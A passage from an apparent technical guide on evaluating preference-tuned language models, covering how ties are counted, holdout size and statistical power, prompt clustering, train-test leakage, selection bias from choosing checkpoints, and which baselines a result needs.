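| Half credit for ties | (20 + 35) / 100 | 55% | 45% |
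| Ties left out | 20 / 30 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

A reader who takes 50% as the break-even point would conclude from these figures that the tuned model lost badly, won narrowly or won easily, depending on how ties are counted. The rule can also change which of two models looks better. A second tuned model with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties against the same opponent leads the first by 45% to 20% on wins out of all prompts, matches it at 55% when ties get half credit, and trails it by 56.3% to 66.7% when ties are left out.

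Counting wins out of all prompts is defensible when the question is how often users would get a better answer. The loss rate has to appear beside the win rate, because 20% wins with 10% losses is a very different result from 20% wins with 70% losses. Under this rule 50% is not the break-even point, and both models in the example have win rates below 50%.

Counting a tie as half a win suits most comparisons between models. It keeps every prompt, the two models' scores add up to 100%, and a score of 50% means neither model is ahead. The score equals 50% plus half the difference between the win and loss rates, so it measures the net advantage. But many ties pull the score towards 50%, so a model that is better on a few prompts and equal on the rest can score only slightly above 50%.

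A win rate that leaves out ties measures how often the judge favours a model when it sees a difference. That makes sense if the ties come from prompts too easy to separate any two models, such as simple factual questions. But the 66.7% in the example is based on 30 prompts, and a reader who isn't told about the other 70 will overestimate both the size of the improvement and the evidence for it. A standard sign test also ignores ties, so it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10 for 20 wins and 10 losses, whichever of the three win rates the paper reports. Reporting the number of wins, losses and ties takes one line and lets readers apply any rule for counting ties.

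### How recent papers count ties

Ties are common when a language model acts as the judge and scores each response on a short scale. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained judges in *IRPM* that write a critique of one response and then score it from 0 to 10. Their 32-billion-parameter version gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs on average, ranging from 5.0% on *RewardBench* to 11.3% on a set of human preferences. They gave each tie half credit, which is the expected accuracy of breaking ties at random.

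Song and colleagues state their rule for ties clearly, and it affects their comparisons. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, their judge scored 74.6% with 9.0% of pairs tied. Counting ties as errors would lower that to 70.1%, and leaving them out would raise it to 77.0%. They report that their judge beat J1-Qwen-32B-MultiTask, which compares responses in pairs and scored 71.4%, but it would have lost if ties had counted as errors. The figures for other judges came from earlier publications and leaderboards, which may treat ties differently.

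Averaging several scores for each response removes most ties, since averages take more values than single scores. With eight scores per response, the average tie rate fell to 0.47%. Accuracy over the benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%, and Song and colleagues name the high initial tie rate as a key factor. A tie already earns half credit, so breaking every tie correctly on *RM-Bench*, where 5.1% of pairs were tied, would have added less than 2.6 points. Accuracy there rose by 5.2 points, so averaging must also have corrected pairs that were not tied.

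Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, left ties out. Their method asks a judge many small questions about two responses, each with the answer A, B or not applicable, and takes the majority. If A and B get equal votes, the pair is a tie and doesn't enter the accuracy. They tested three judges on 1,000 pairs from *RewardBench* and published the tie rates, which makes it possible to rescore the results:

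| Judge | Tied | Accuracy, ties left out (as published) | Half credit | Ties as errors | One overall question, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.3% | 66.3% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 69.1% |
| Flash Lite | 2.6% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 79.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.5% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 93.6% |

The last column shows the same judges' scores when they answer a single question about which response is better. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches only on pairs that *SESSE* could decide, which is fair for those pairs. On those pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 3.5 points lower with *SESSE* than with the single question. Over all pairs, with half credit for ties, it scored 6.3 points lower.

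The rule also affects Lee and colleagues' comparison of Gemini 2.5 Flash with RISE-Judge, a model trained specifically for judging. They quote 92.7% for RISE-Judge and place Gemini, at 93.3%, in the same tier. If RISE-Judge's figure covers all its pairs, giving Gemini half credit for ties would put it slightly behind instead of slightly ahead. "The same tier" still seems fair, since a difference of this size on 1,000 pairs could easily be due to chance.

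Half credit may also be too harsh on these judges. When they had to answer the single question about the tied pairs, they were right 67 to 70% of the time, so a tie in the vote didn't mean the judge had no useful information. Lee and colleagues conclude that tied pairs are harder. The evidence is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose accuracy fell from 94.5% on decided pairs to 69.5% on about 35 tied ones. Qwen2-VL-7B had by far the most ties, but its accuracy fell by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

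### What labelled ties do in training

Plain DPO can't use a tie as a label because its loss needs a chosen and a rejected response. Developers therefore often discard pairs whose responses are similar in quality, as Meta did for Llama 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2024) replaces the Bradley-Terry model inside DPO with two older models that give ties their own probability.

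The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold τ. With d again for the reward gap,

$$p(\text{chosen wins}) = \sigma(d-\tau), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\tau}-1)\,\sigma(d-\tau)\,\sigma(-d-\tau)$$

The Davidson model, from 1970, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, with a parameter ν for how common ties are:

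$$p(\text{chosen wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad p(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-d/2}}{1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

The Rao-Kupper model with τ at 0 and the Davidson model with ν at 0 both become the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Yang and colleagues set τ to log 3 and ν to 1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At a gap of 2, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chosen response an 88% chance of winning. Rao-Kupper gives it a 71% chance of winning and a 25% chance of a tie, and Davidson gives it 53% and 39%.

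For a pair with a clear winner, training with either model widens the gap, as DPO does. For a labelled tie, it pushes the gap towards zero, whichever response is ahead. Plain DPO doesn't do this, so if its data includes a near-tie with one response arbitrarily labelled chosen, the loss always pushes to widen the gap in that response's favour.

The experiments covered translation and summarisation. For translation, the researchers sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered task performance at nearly every distance from the reference model. When trained on both clear and tied pairs, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson variants of DPO performed about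 as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model. The benefit for a current chat model is uncertain because the models are old and small, and the researchers used BLEURT both to choose the translation pairs and to score the results.

They also tested whether the models could tell ties from clear preferences, using held-out translation pairs of which half were ties. With β at 0.1 and the Rao-Kupper formula, plain DPO trained on clear pairs recognised 87.1% of clear pairs but only 33.1% of ties, or 60.1% overall. The Rao-Kupper version recognised 74.5% of clear pairs and 71.7% of ties, or 73.1% overall. An untouched model scores 50% overall, because its gap is always zero and the formula labels every pair a tie, which is right for all the ties and none of the clear pairs. With β at 1.0, plain DPO trained on clear pairs scored 50.1%, almost the same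 as an untouched model.

Plain DPO trained only on clear pairs also gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1, even though the two responses were about equally good. Reward accuracy can't detect this overconfidence because it measures only which response scores higher, not by how much. Near-ties in a holdout also limit the accuracy any model can reach. If 30% of the pairs have no real winner and an arbitrary label, even a model that ranks every other pair correctly has an expected accuracy of only 85%.

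## How large a holdout must be

A holdout is a sample of the comparisons a model could face, so any accuracy measured on it depends partly on chance. If a model ranks 30 of 50 pairs correctly, it could easily rank 26 or 34 of another 50 correctly. The effect of chance on accuracy shrinks slowly as the holdout grows, and many reported differences are too small to distinguish from chance with the holdouts used.

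### Margin of error and power

Suppose the pairs are independent random draws and the model would rank a share p of all such pairs correctly. The number of correct pairs among n then follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples have an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, p. When p is 60%, that margin is about ±14 percentage points for 50 pairs, ±10 for 100, ±4 for 500 and ±2 for 2,000. Halving the margin requires four times as many pairs.

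The usual public holdouts are at the upper end of this range. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of reward models, lists test sets of 915 pairs for HelpSteer3, 1,728 for UltraFeedback, and about 2,300 for each half of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Their margins at 60% range from ±3.2 points for the smallest set to ±2.0 for the largest. These margins account only for which pairs happened to be in the holdout. Variation between training runs and mistakes in the labels add further uncertainty.

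To plan a holdout, an evaluator needs the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For a test against chance at the 5% level, the number of pairs that gives 80% power is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

A true accuracy of 60% takes about 200 pairs, 55% about 800, and 52% about 4,900. At 70%, about 50 are enough.

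A smaller holdout may miss a real effect, and it also exaggerates the effects it does detect. With 50 pairs, a model must get at least 33 correct, or 66%, for the result to be significant under an exact test. A model with a true accuracy of 60% reaches that threshold about one time in four, and its reported accuracy is then at least 6 points too high. If only significant results are published, the published figures from small holdouts will be too high on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language research were too small for many of the effects that papers reported as significant.

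### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. That wastes information when both models ranked the same pairs, because pairs that both got right or both got wrong don't help to separate them. McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the pairs on which exactly one model was right. Let b be the number that only model A got right and c the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, and

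$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

roughly follows a standard normal distribution. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose A scores 65% and B scores 60% on 1,000 pairs. If they disagree on 470 pairs, A is right on 260 of them and B on 210, and z is 2.3. If they disagree on only 90, the split is 70 to 20 and z is 5.3. A leads by five points in both cases, but the evidence is far stronger in the second. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

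Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power at the 5% level:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2, \qquad \sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here δ is the difference between the accuracies p_A and p_B, and ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, which is high when they tend to get the same pairs right. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with ρ at 0.3, σ_D² is 0.327 and the test needs 1,028 pairs. With ρ at 0.8, it would need about 290. If each model had a separate holdout, each would need about 1,470.

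Solving the same formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a holdout of a given size will reveal with 80% power:

$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The table uses the σ_D of the example and normal approximations throughout.

| Pairs | 95% margin at 60% accuracy | Power to tell 60% from chance | Minimum detectable effect between two models, ρ = 0.3 |
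|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | 29% | 23 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 52% | 16 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | 81% | 11 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 points | over 99% | 7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | over 99% | 5 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 points | over 99% | 4 points |

A holdout of 500 pairs is easily large enough to show that a model has learned something from its training data, but it will often miss a five-point difference between two training methods. It can detect smaller differences when the two models' results are highly correlated. Two variants of DPO with the same starting model and training pairs probably agree on most held-out pairs, and if their correlation ρ is 0.8, 500 pairs are enough to detect a difference of about 4 points. Evaluators should measure ρ rather than assume it, since Kotawala found values from 0.45 to 0.99 among neighbouring models near the top of one leaderboard.

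Standard power calculators can easily lead a user to choose too small a holdout. Three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala tried, including the widely used G*Power, return 736 items per model for the 65% against 60% example. A user who multiplies that by 1 − ρ to allow for pairing gets 515, which is half the correct number. The error comes from the adjustment, not the calculators, because the 736 is based on a different variance formula from the one the adjustment requires.

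### How many leaderboard gaps pass the test

Kotawala applied the formula to two public leaderboards. The older, version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, supplied 40 comparisons among five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved, meaning the benchmark had fewer items than N* for a gap of the observed size. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. Every gap above 5 points was resolved.

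The other comparison used the leaderboard's second version and covered its ten best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Even with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between models ranked next to each other were unresolved, including one of 0.08 points.

A gap must be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero to count as resolved, but only 1.96 to be significant at the 5% level, so a significant gap can still be unresolved. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. An approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact one 0.054, and the benchmark had about half the items needed to resolve the gap. An unresolved gap may still be real, but a repeat with new questions could easily fail to detect it. Kotawala checked the formula on real data by drawing samples of size N* for three pairs of models. McNemar's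 test detected the difference in 80 to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

These benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, but the same arithmetic applies to preference accuracy, which is also a count of right and wrong answers. The arithmetic also helps in judging some of the smaller claims about training methods, such as the half-point lead over DPO that Qu and colleagues reported for SimPO on AlpacaEval 2. If each prompt counted as a plain win or loss, confirming that lead would take tens of thousands of prompts unless the two models' results were almost identical.

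Testing many pairs of models requires a still larger holdout, because each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. With a Bonferroni correction for all 40 comparisons on the older leaderboard, N* roughly doubles and the number of unresolved comparisons rises from 11 to 14. *evalci* corrects for every comparison the evaluator ran, so an evaluator can't test 40 pairs and correct for only the three that appear in the paper.

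### Holdouts below 100 pairs

The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, where it usually produces error bars that are too small. In an extreme case, if a model ranks all 15 pairs in a holdout correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

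The bootstrap, a popular alternative, fails in the same way. It draws new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate the uncertainty. If all 15 observed answers are correct, every new sample has the same average, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the common methods by simulation and built the recommendations into a software package, evalstats. For a single accuracy with fewer than 100 items, the package uses the Wilson interval:

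$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson interval for accuracy is 80% to 100% when 15 of 15 pairs are correct, and 36% to 80% when 9 of 15 are correct. The second result is typical of preference accuracy, so a holdout of 15 pairs usually gives a very imprecise estimate.

evalstats uses the Bonett-Price interval for the difference between two models on the same items. This interval adds one to each of the disagreement counts, b and c, before applying the usual formula. For a p-value, evalstats uses the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which uses exact binomial probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed result. If A wins 8 disagreements and B wins 2, the exact p-value is 0.11 and the mid-p value is 0.065.

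Arawjo measured how often each method's 95% interval contained the true value. The simulated results for right-or-wrong data were:

| Items | One accuracy: bootstrap | One accuracy: Wilson | Difference: bootstrap | Difference: Bonett-Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 63% | 99% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 89% | 97% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The case against them is somewhat weaker for preference accuracy than the table suggests, because the simulations included extreme success rates such as 2% and 98%. On samples from real benchmarks, the bootstrap interval for a difference contained the true value 83% of the time with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. An accuracy near 60% is not extreme, and a bootstrap interval on 80 pairs is probably not far off. But the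 Wilson and Bonett-Price intervals are just as easy to compute and performed well on both simulated and real data, so there is little reason to use the bootstrap instead.

The safer methods are cautious and often miss real differences. In the simulations with 20 items and no true difference, the mid-p test gave a false positive about 1% of the time, when 5% was allowed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for small samples. Arawjo found that the Bowyer method for paired data did slightly worse than Bonett-Price in its worst cases, ran far more slowly, and deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

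The evalstats package reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo describes this cutoff as loosely informed by the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. The cutoff also draws on other researchers' finding that correcting a judge's scores with very few human labels works badly. Reaching 15 items doesn't make a holdout adequate. With 15 pairs, a model must rank 12 correctly, or 80%, before an exact test can distinguish its accuracy from chance.

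### Several pairs per prompt

All these calculations assume that pairs are independent. Preference datasets often violate that assumption because they contain several responses to each prompt. Four ranked responses make six pairs, and a model that handles the prompt badly may get most of the six wrong.

The design effect measures the loss. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation ρ between the results of pairs that share a prompt, the variance grows by a factor of

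$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and dividing the number of pairs by this factor gives the effective size. Suppose a holdout has 600 pairs, six for each of 100 prompts, and ρ is 0.3. The factor is 2.5, so the holdout is worth 240 independent pairs. Its margin at 60% accuracy is ±6.2 points rather than the ±3.9 that the simple formula gives.

In an extreme case, the loss is much larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used school maths problems in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. The accuracy of a small maths model had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval hardly changed in width, but the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

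On one benchmark, the correlation ρ between variants of the same template was about 0.74, because a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Neither benchmark contains preference pairs, so evaluators need to estimate ρ from their own data.

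Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, to language model evaluation. An evaluator can get a similar result by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because it tests models on many paraphrases of each one. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

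Resampling prompts works only if there are enough of them. With ten templates, Qiu found that 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ beforehand from 15 other questions and widening the ordinary interval to match raised this to 93–98% in the concentrated designs. For a new preference holdout, the simplest solution is to use one pair per prompt. With a budget of 600 labels, 600 prompts with one pair each are better than 100 prompts with six.

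When the result is a difference between two models, the effect of clustering depends on how similar that difference is within each cluster. A hard prompt that both models fail adds nothing to the difference. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters and found a median correlation of only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, this nearly doubles the variance. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036 and the required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621, because most of their 6.6-point gap came from a few subjects. Among the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, the number of unresolved comparisons rose from four to six.

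Whether six is the right count depends on the claim. Qiu ran a similar calculation on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a cluster. The formula predicted the extra variance fairly well when the mix of subjects changed from draw to draw. When the mix was fixed, ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time and needed no correction. MMLU-Pro has a fixed mix, so four of nine seems the fairer count for a claim about its 14 subjects, and six of nine for a claim that extends to other subjects. Kotawala presents the clustered result as a sensitivity analysis, and the count ranged from five to nine under other meaningful ways of grouping the questions.

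### Prompts shared with training

If a held-out prompt also appears in the training pairs, the model has already learned something about which answers to that prompt people prefer. Suppose 30% of a holdout's prompts are in the training set, and the model ranks 80% of those pairs correctly but only 60% of the others. The reported accuracy is 66%. A larger holdout with the same overlap would narrow the confidence interval around 66%, but it would not bring the estimate closer to the model's 60% accuracy on prompts outside the training set.

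If someone shuffles all the pairs and splits them at random, pairs with the same prompt can easily end up in both the training data and the holdout. In the university practicum *Natural Language Processing*, Arabov (2026) tells students to split by prompt or conversation identifier instead, and to check with a program that no test prompt was in the training data. The check should cover the final training mix, because the same prompt can enter training through one source dataset and the holdout through another. In *Skywork-Reward*, for example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built their set of about 80,000 pairs from seven public datasets. Exact matching will also miss prompts that differ by a few words.

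Leakage can lower a score as well as raise it. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict preferences from a model's internal activations, and later found errors in its data splits. For one classifier, it had assigned the chosen and rejected responses in each pair to training or test separately, so 74% of the test responses had their partner in the training set. The classifier had learned to associate features of each conversation with the partner's label, which is always the opposite of the test response's label, so it scored 21.75%, far below chance. When the data were split by pair, it scored above chance.

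Another of their classifiers had scored 84.5%. It used the difference between the activations for the two responses, and the data included each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. Splitting by row put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, and a classifier of this type that fits one version will automatically get the other right.

Overlap sometimes does little harm. Qiu first split the maths templates within each difficulty level, then noticed that most of the original questions had templates from different levels on both sides of the split. Splitting by question instead barely changed the main estimates, but it lowered the estimated correlation for a score based on 16 attempts per problem. Evaluators can check how much overlap matters by reporting accuracy separately on prompts that don't appear in training.

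### Choosing settings on the holdout

A holdout also loses its value when developers use it to choose between checkpoints, learning rates or values of β. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on the same 100 pairs. The standard error is 4.9 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will score about 69%, 9 points above its true accuracy. If all 20 checkpoints guessed at random, the best would score about 59%.

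Real checkpoints share many of their errors because they rank mostly the same pairs correctly. Luck that they share raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which one comes out on top. If r is the correlation between their errors and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the average overstatement is

$$\kappa_K \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.8, the overstatement falls from 9 points to about 4, but the shared part of the error remains in the reported score as ordinary sampling error. With independent errors and 2,000 pairs, the overstatement would be about 2 points.

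If some checkpoints are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the overstatement in this case as (1 − h²)σκ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, equal to that of the noise. Then h² is 0.5 and σ is 6.9 points. The winner will look about 13 points better than the average checkpoint, and about half of that lead will be real. Selection is therefore still useful, but it is a mistake to report the score used to select the winner.

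Accepting a change only when it appears to help creates the same bias, even with a single candidate. If a change truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points, it will appear to help about one time in six. In those cases, by the paper's calculation, the measured effect averages about 7.6 points better than the true one.

Selecting the best result on a holdout can inflate its score even if no one trains on the holdout. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about choosing prompts, where the model's weights never change but the best prompt's score on the labelled data still overstates how well it performs.

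Separate validation and test sets solve the problem but slightly widen the margin of error. A developer with 1,000 held-out pairs could use 300 for selection and keep 700 for the final score, which widens the margin from ±3.0 to ±3.6 points. When there are too few pairs for a single fixed split, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers a method that repeatedly splits the data, selects on one part and scores on the other, and adjusts its intervals for the selection. In one test on maths questions, its estimates were within 0.1 points of the selection procedure's average performance, which can differ from the accuracy of the one model a developer releases.

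### When a small holdout is enough

Good labels can take a long time to collect. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to compare two answers to a medical question, 50 pairs take about 17 hours and 800 take about 270. A general-purpose holdout with thousands of cheap labels may be a poor substitute if the labellers can't tell which medical answer is right.

A small holdout can be enough to detect a large effect. If the true accuracy is 80%, a test on 30 pairs has about a 94% chance of ruling out a coin flip. In a comparison of two models, six disagreements that all favour the same model are significant at the 5% level, with an exact p-value of 0.03. But 30 or 50 pairs can't show that two models are equally good, because a non-significant result is compatible with differences of more than 10 points in either direction. Such a claim needs a non-inferiority test and usually far more data.

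Evaluators can also get by with fewer expert labels if experts judge only the pairs on which the two models disagree. Each model's choice between the two responses is known before anyone labels the pair. When both models choose the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't affect McNemar's test. In the example of 65% against 60%, the models disagree on about a third of the 1,028 pairs, which leaves about 340 to label. However, these labels measure the difference between the models' accuracies but not the accuracy of either one.

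Evaluators can also combine a few expert labels with an automatic judge. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores every item, people label a random subset, and the evaluator uses that subset to estimate and correct the judge's errors. The correction works only if the subset is truly random. Arawjo calculates that 30 human labels and 300 judge scores are worth about 47 human labels if the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, so even a fairly good judge adds the equivalent of only about 17 labels here. Below 0.4, the gain is rarely worth the trouble, and below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use.

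## Which baselines a result needs

To interpret a win rate of 22.7%, readers need to know what a comparable model scores without the new method. Each kind of comparison model, or baseline, rules out a different explanation for the result.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The untouched starting model | The model was already this good |
| Supervised training on the chosen responses only | Imitating good responses was enough, and the comparisons added nothing |
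| The standard method with equal data and compute | The gain came from more examples, labels or training steps |
| Standard DPO, tuned as carefully as the new method | The gain came from a more thorough search for settings |
| The same method with other random seeds | One run was lucky |

A developer who only wants to show that tuning improved a model needs the starting model and a few seeds, while a paper that proposes a new loss needs all five.

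### The untouched starting model

The starting model should answer the same prompts as the tuned models, with the same sampling settings and the same judge. (Reward accuracy can't serve for this comparison, because the starting model ties on every pair.)

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to tune Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, separately on each of 14 preference datasets. Averaged over six categories of tests, including reasoning, coding and safety, the starting model scored 56.8 and the tuned models scored between 51.5 and 61.0. Without the starting model's score, readers could still have ranked the datasets, but they couldn't have known that three of them made the model worse.

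Tuning on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, produced the lowest score. It raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7 and lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

### Supervised training on the chosen responses

A preference pair gives the model a response to imitate as well as a comparison to learn from. If the chosen responses come from a much stronger model, ordinary supervised training on them may produce most of the gain attributed to preference tuning. To test this, the evaluator trains the same starting model on only the chosen responses, for the same number of steps as in preference tuning.

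Results tables in this field usually have a row labelled SFT, but it normally shows the scores of the starting model. Qu and colleagues, following the SimPO set-up, trained theirs on UltraChat, a set of dialogues, before using any UltraFeedback pairs. Their table has no row for a model trained only on the chosen UltraFeedback responses.

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026; not the Li of the likelihood study above) ran a close variant of this baseline. The study, called OXRL after its software, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes on the GSM8K maths problems. DPO learned from pairs of the model's own attempts, and supervised training used the dataset's worked solutions. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO raised accuracy from 31.2% to 49.1%, but supervised training raised it to 54.4%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8%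 to 83.9%, while supervised training raised it only to 76.4%.

The worked solutions differ from the chosen responses, so OXRL doesn't exactly isolate the value of the comparisons. The supervised baseline also needs its own learning rate. Li used the same rate for both methods, whereas *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) used a rate 20 times higher for supervised training than for DPO. Li's supervised run at 7 billion parameters may therefore have used too low a learning rate to be a fair baseline.

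### Equal data and compute

New methods often use more examples, labels or training steps than the baseline. Ivison and colleagues took care over this when they compared PPO with DPO on five datasets. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs for both methods, and PPO came out ahead on all five, by 0.7 points on average. They had also trained DPO on three of those datasets in full:

| Dataset | DPO, full data | DPO, reduced data | PPO, reduced data |
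|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |

With unequal data, DPO would have won all three comparisons.

PPO used more computation than DPO even with equal data. Its best average score was 62.8, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, against 61.0 for DPO. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, PPO scored 62.2, so a third of its 1.8-point lead came from the larger reward model. These models are old, and PPO's advantage may be different on current ones.

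Chittepu and colleagues tested a method that uses twice as many training examples as its baselines. Labellers compare two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger. Training then pushes the reward gap of the stronger pair above that of the weaker one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(d_{\text{strong}} - d_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

Here d is the gap between the implicit rewards in a pair, and training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number. From about 60,000 UltraFeedback preferences, the researchers made 120,000 such comparisons, using the dataset's own scores in place of labellers. To match the extra training, they ran the baselines for two epochs (passes through the data) as well as one. A reward model judged the responses of Llama 3.2 3B against those of standard DPO:

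| Method | Win rate, one epoch (%) | Win rate, two epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fixed margin | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| DPO with margins from the dataset's scores | 61.3 | 56.1 |
| DPO with pairs weighted by those scores | 53.7 | 59.5 |
| New method, random comparisons | 62.4 | not run |

The second epoch reversed the order of the three baselines and cut the new method's lead over the weighted version from 8.7 points to 2.9. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that extra training doesn't explain their result, and no baseline reached the new method's 62.4% at either training length. But the fairest comparison uses each baseline at its better length, and the best of those scored 61.3%. That leaves a narrow lead of 1.1 points, about the same as the uncertainty in each score over six seeds.

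The baseline that takes its margins from the dataset's scores also tests whether extra information explains the gain. It uses the exact strength of each preference, while the new method uses only which of two preferences is stronger.

Their result on small datasets is less certain. With 7,500 preferences, they report that the new method scored 77% and the baseline, score-based margins, scored 60%. But the new method needed at least four comparisons per preference to reach 77%, and therefore at least four times as many training examples as the baseline. With one comparison per preference, it scored 57%. They report no baselines with longer training at this size, so the extra training steps could account for much of the lead.

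Online reinforcement learning makes a matched comparison even harder because each run takes much more compute. On Li's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best online method beat supervised training by 3.6 points but took 2.8 GPU-hours per run, compared with 0.23 for supervised training. A matched comparison would give the supervised baseline the same compute, for example to try a dozen learning rates.

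### Standard DPO with equal tuning

Qu and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how much the baseline's settings matter. Their method, LSC-DPO, changes β after each batch to keep the average implicit reward gap near a target:

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\, e^{-\eta(z_k - z^*)}$$

In this rule z_k is the average gap in batch k, z* is the target, and η sets how fast β changes. A gap above the target lowers β, and a gap below it raises β. They ran LSC-DPO, standard DPO and two earlier methods that also adjust β, each from five starting values. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama 3 8B base model, whose starting model scored 6.8%:

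| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
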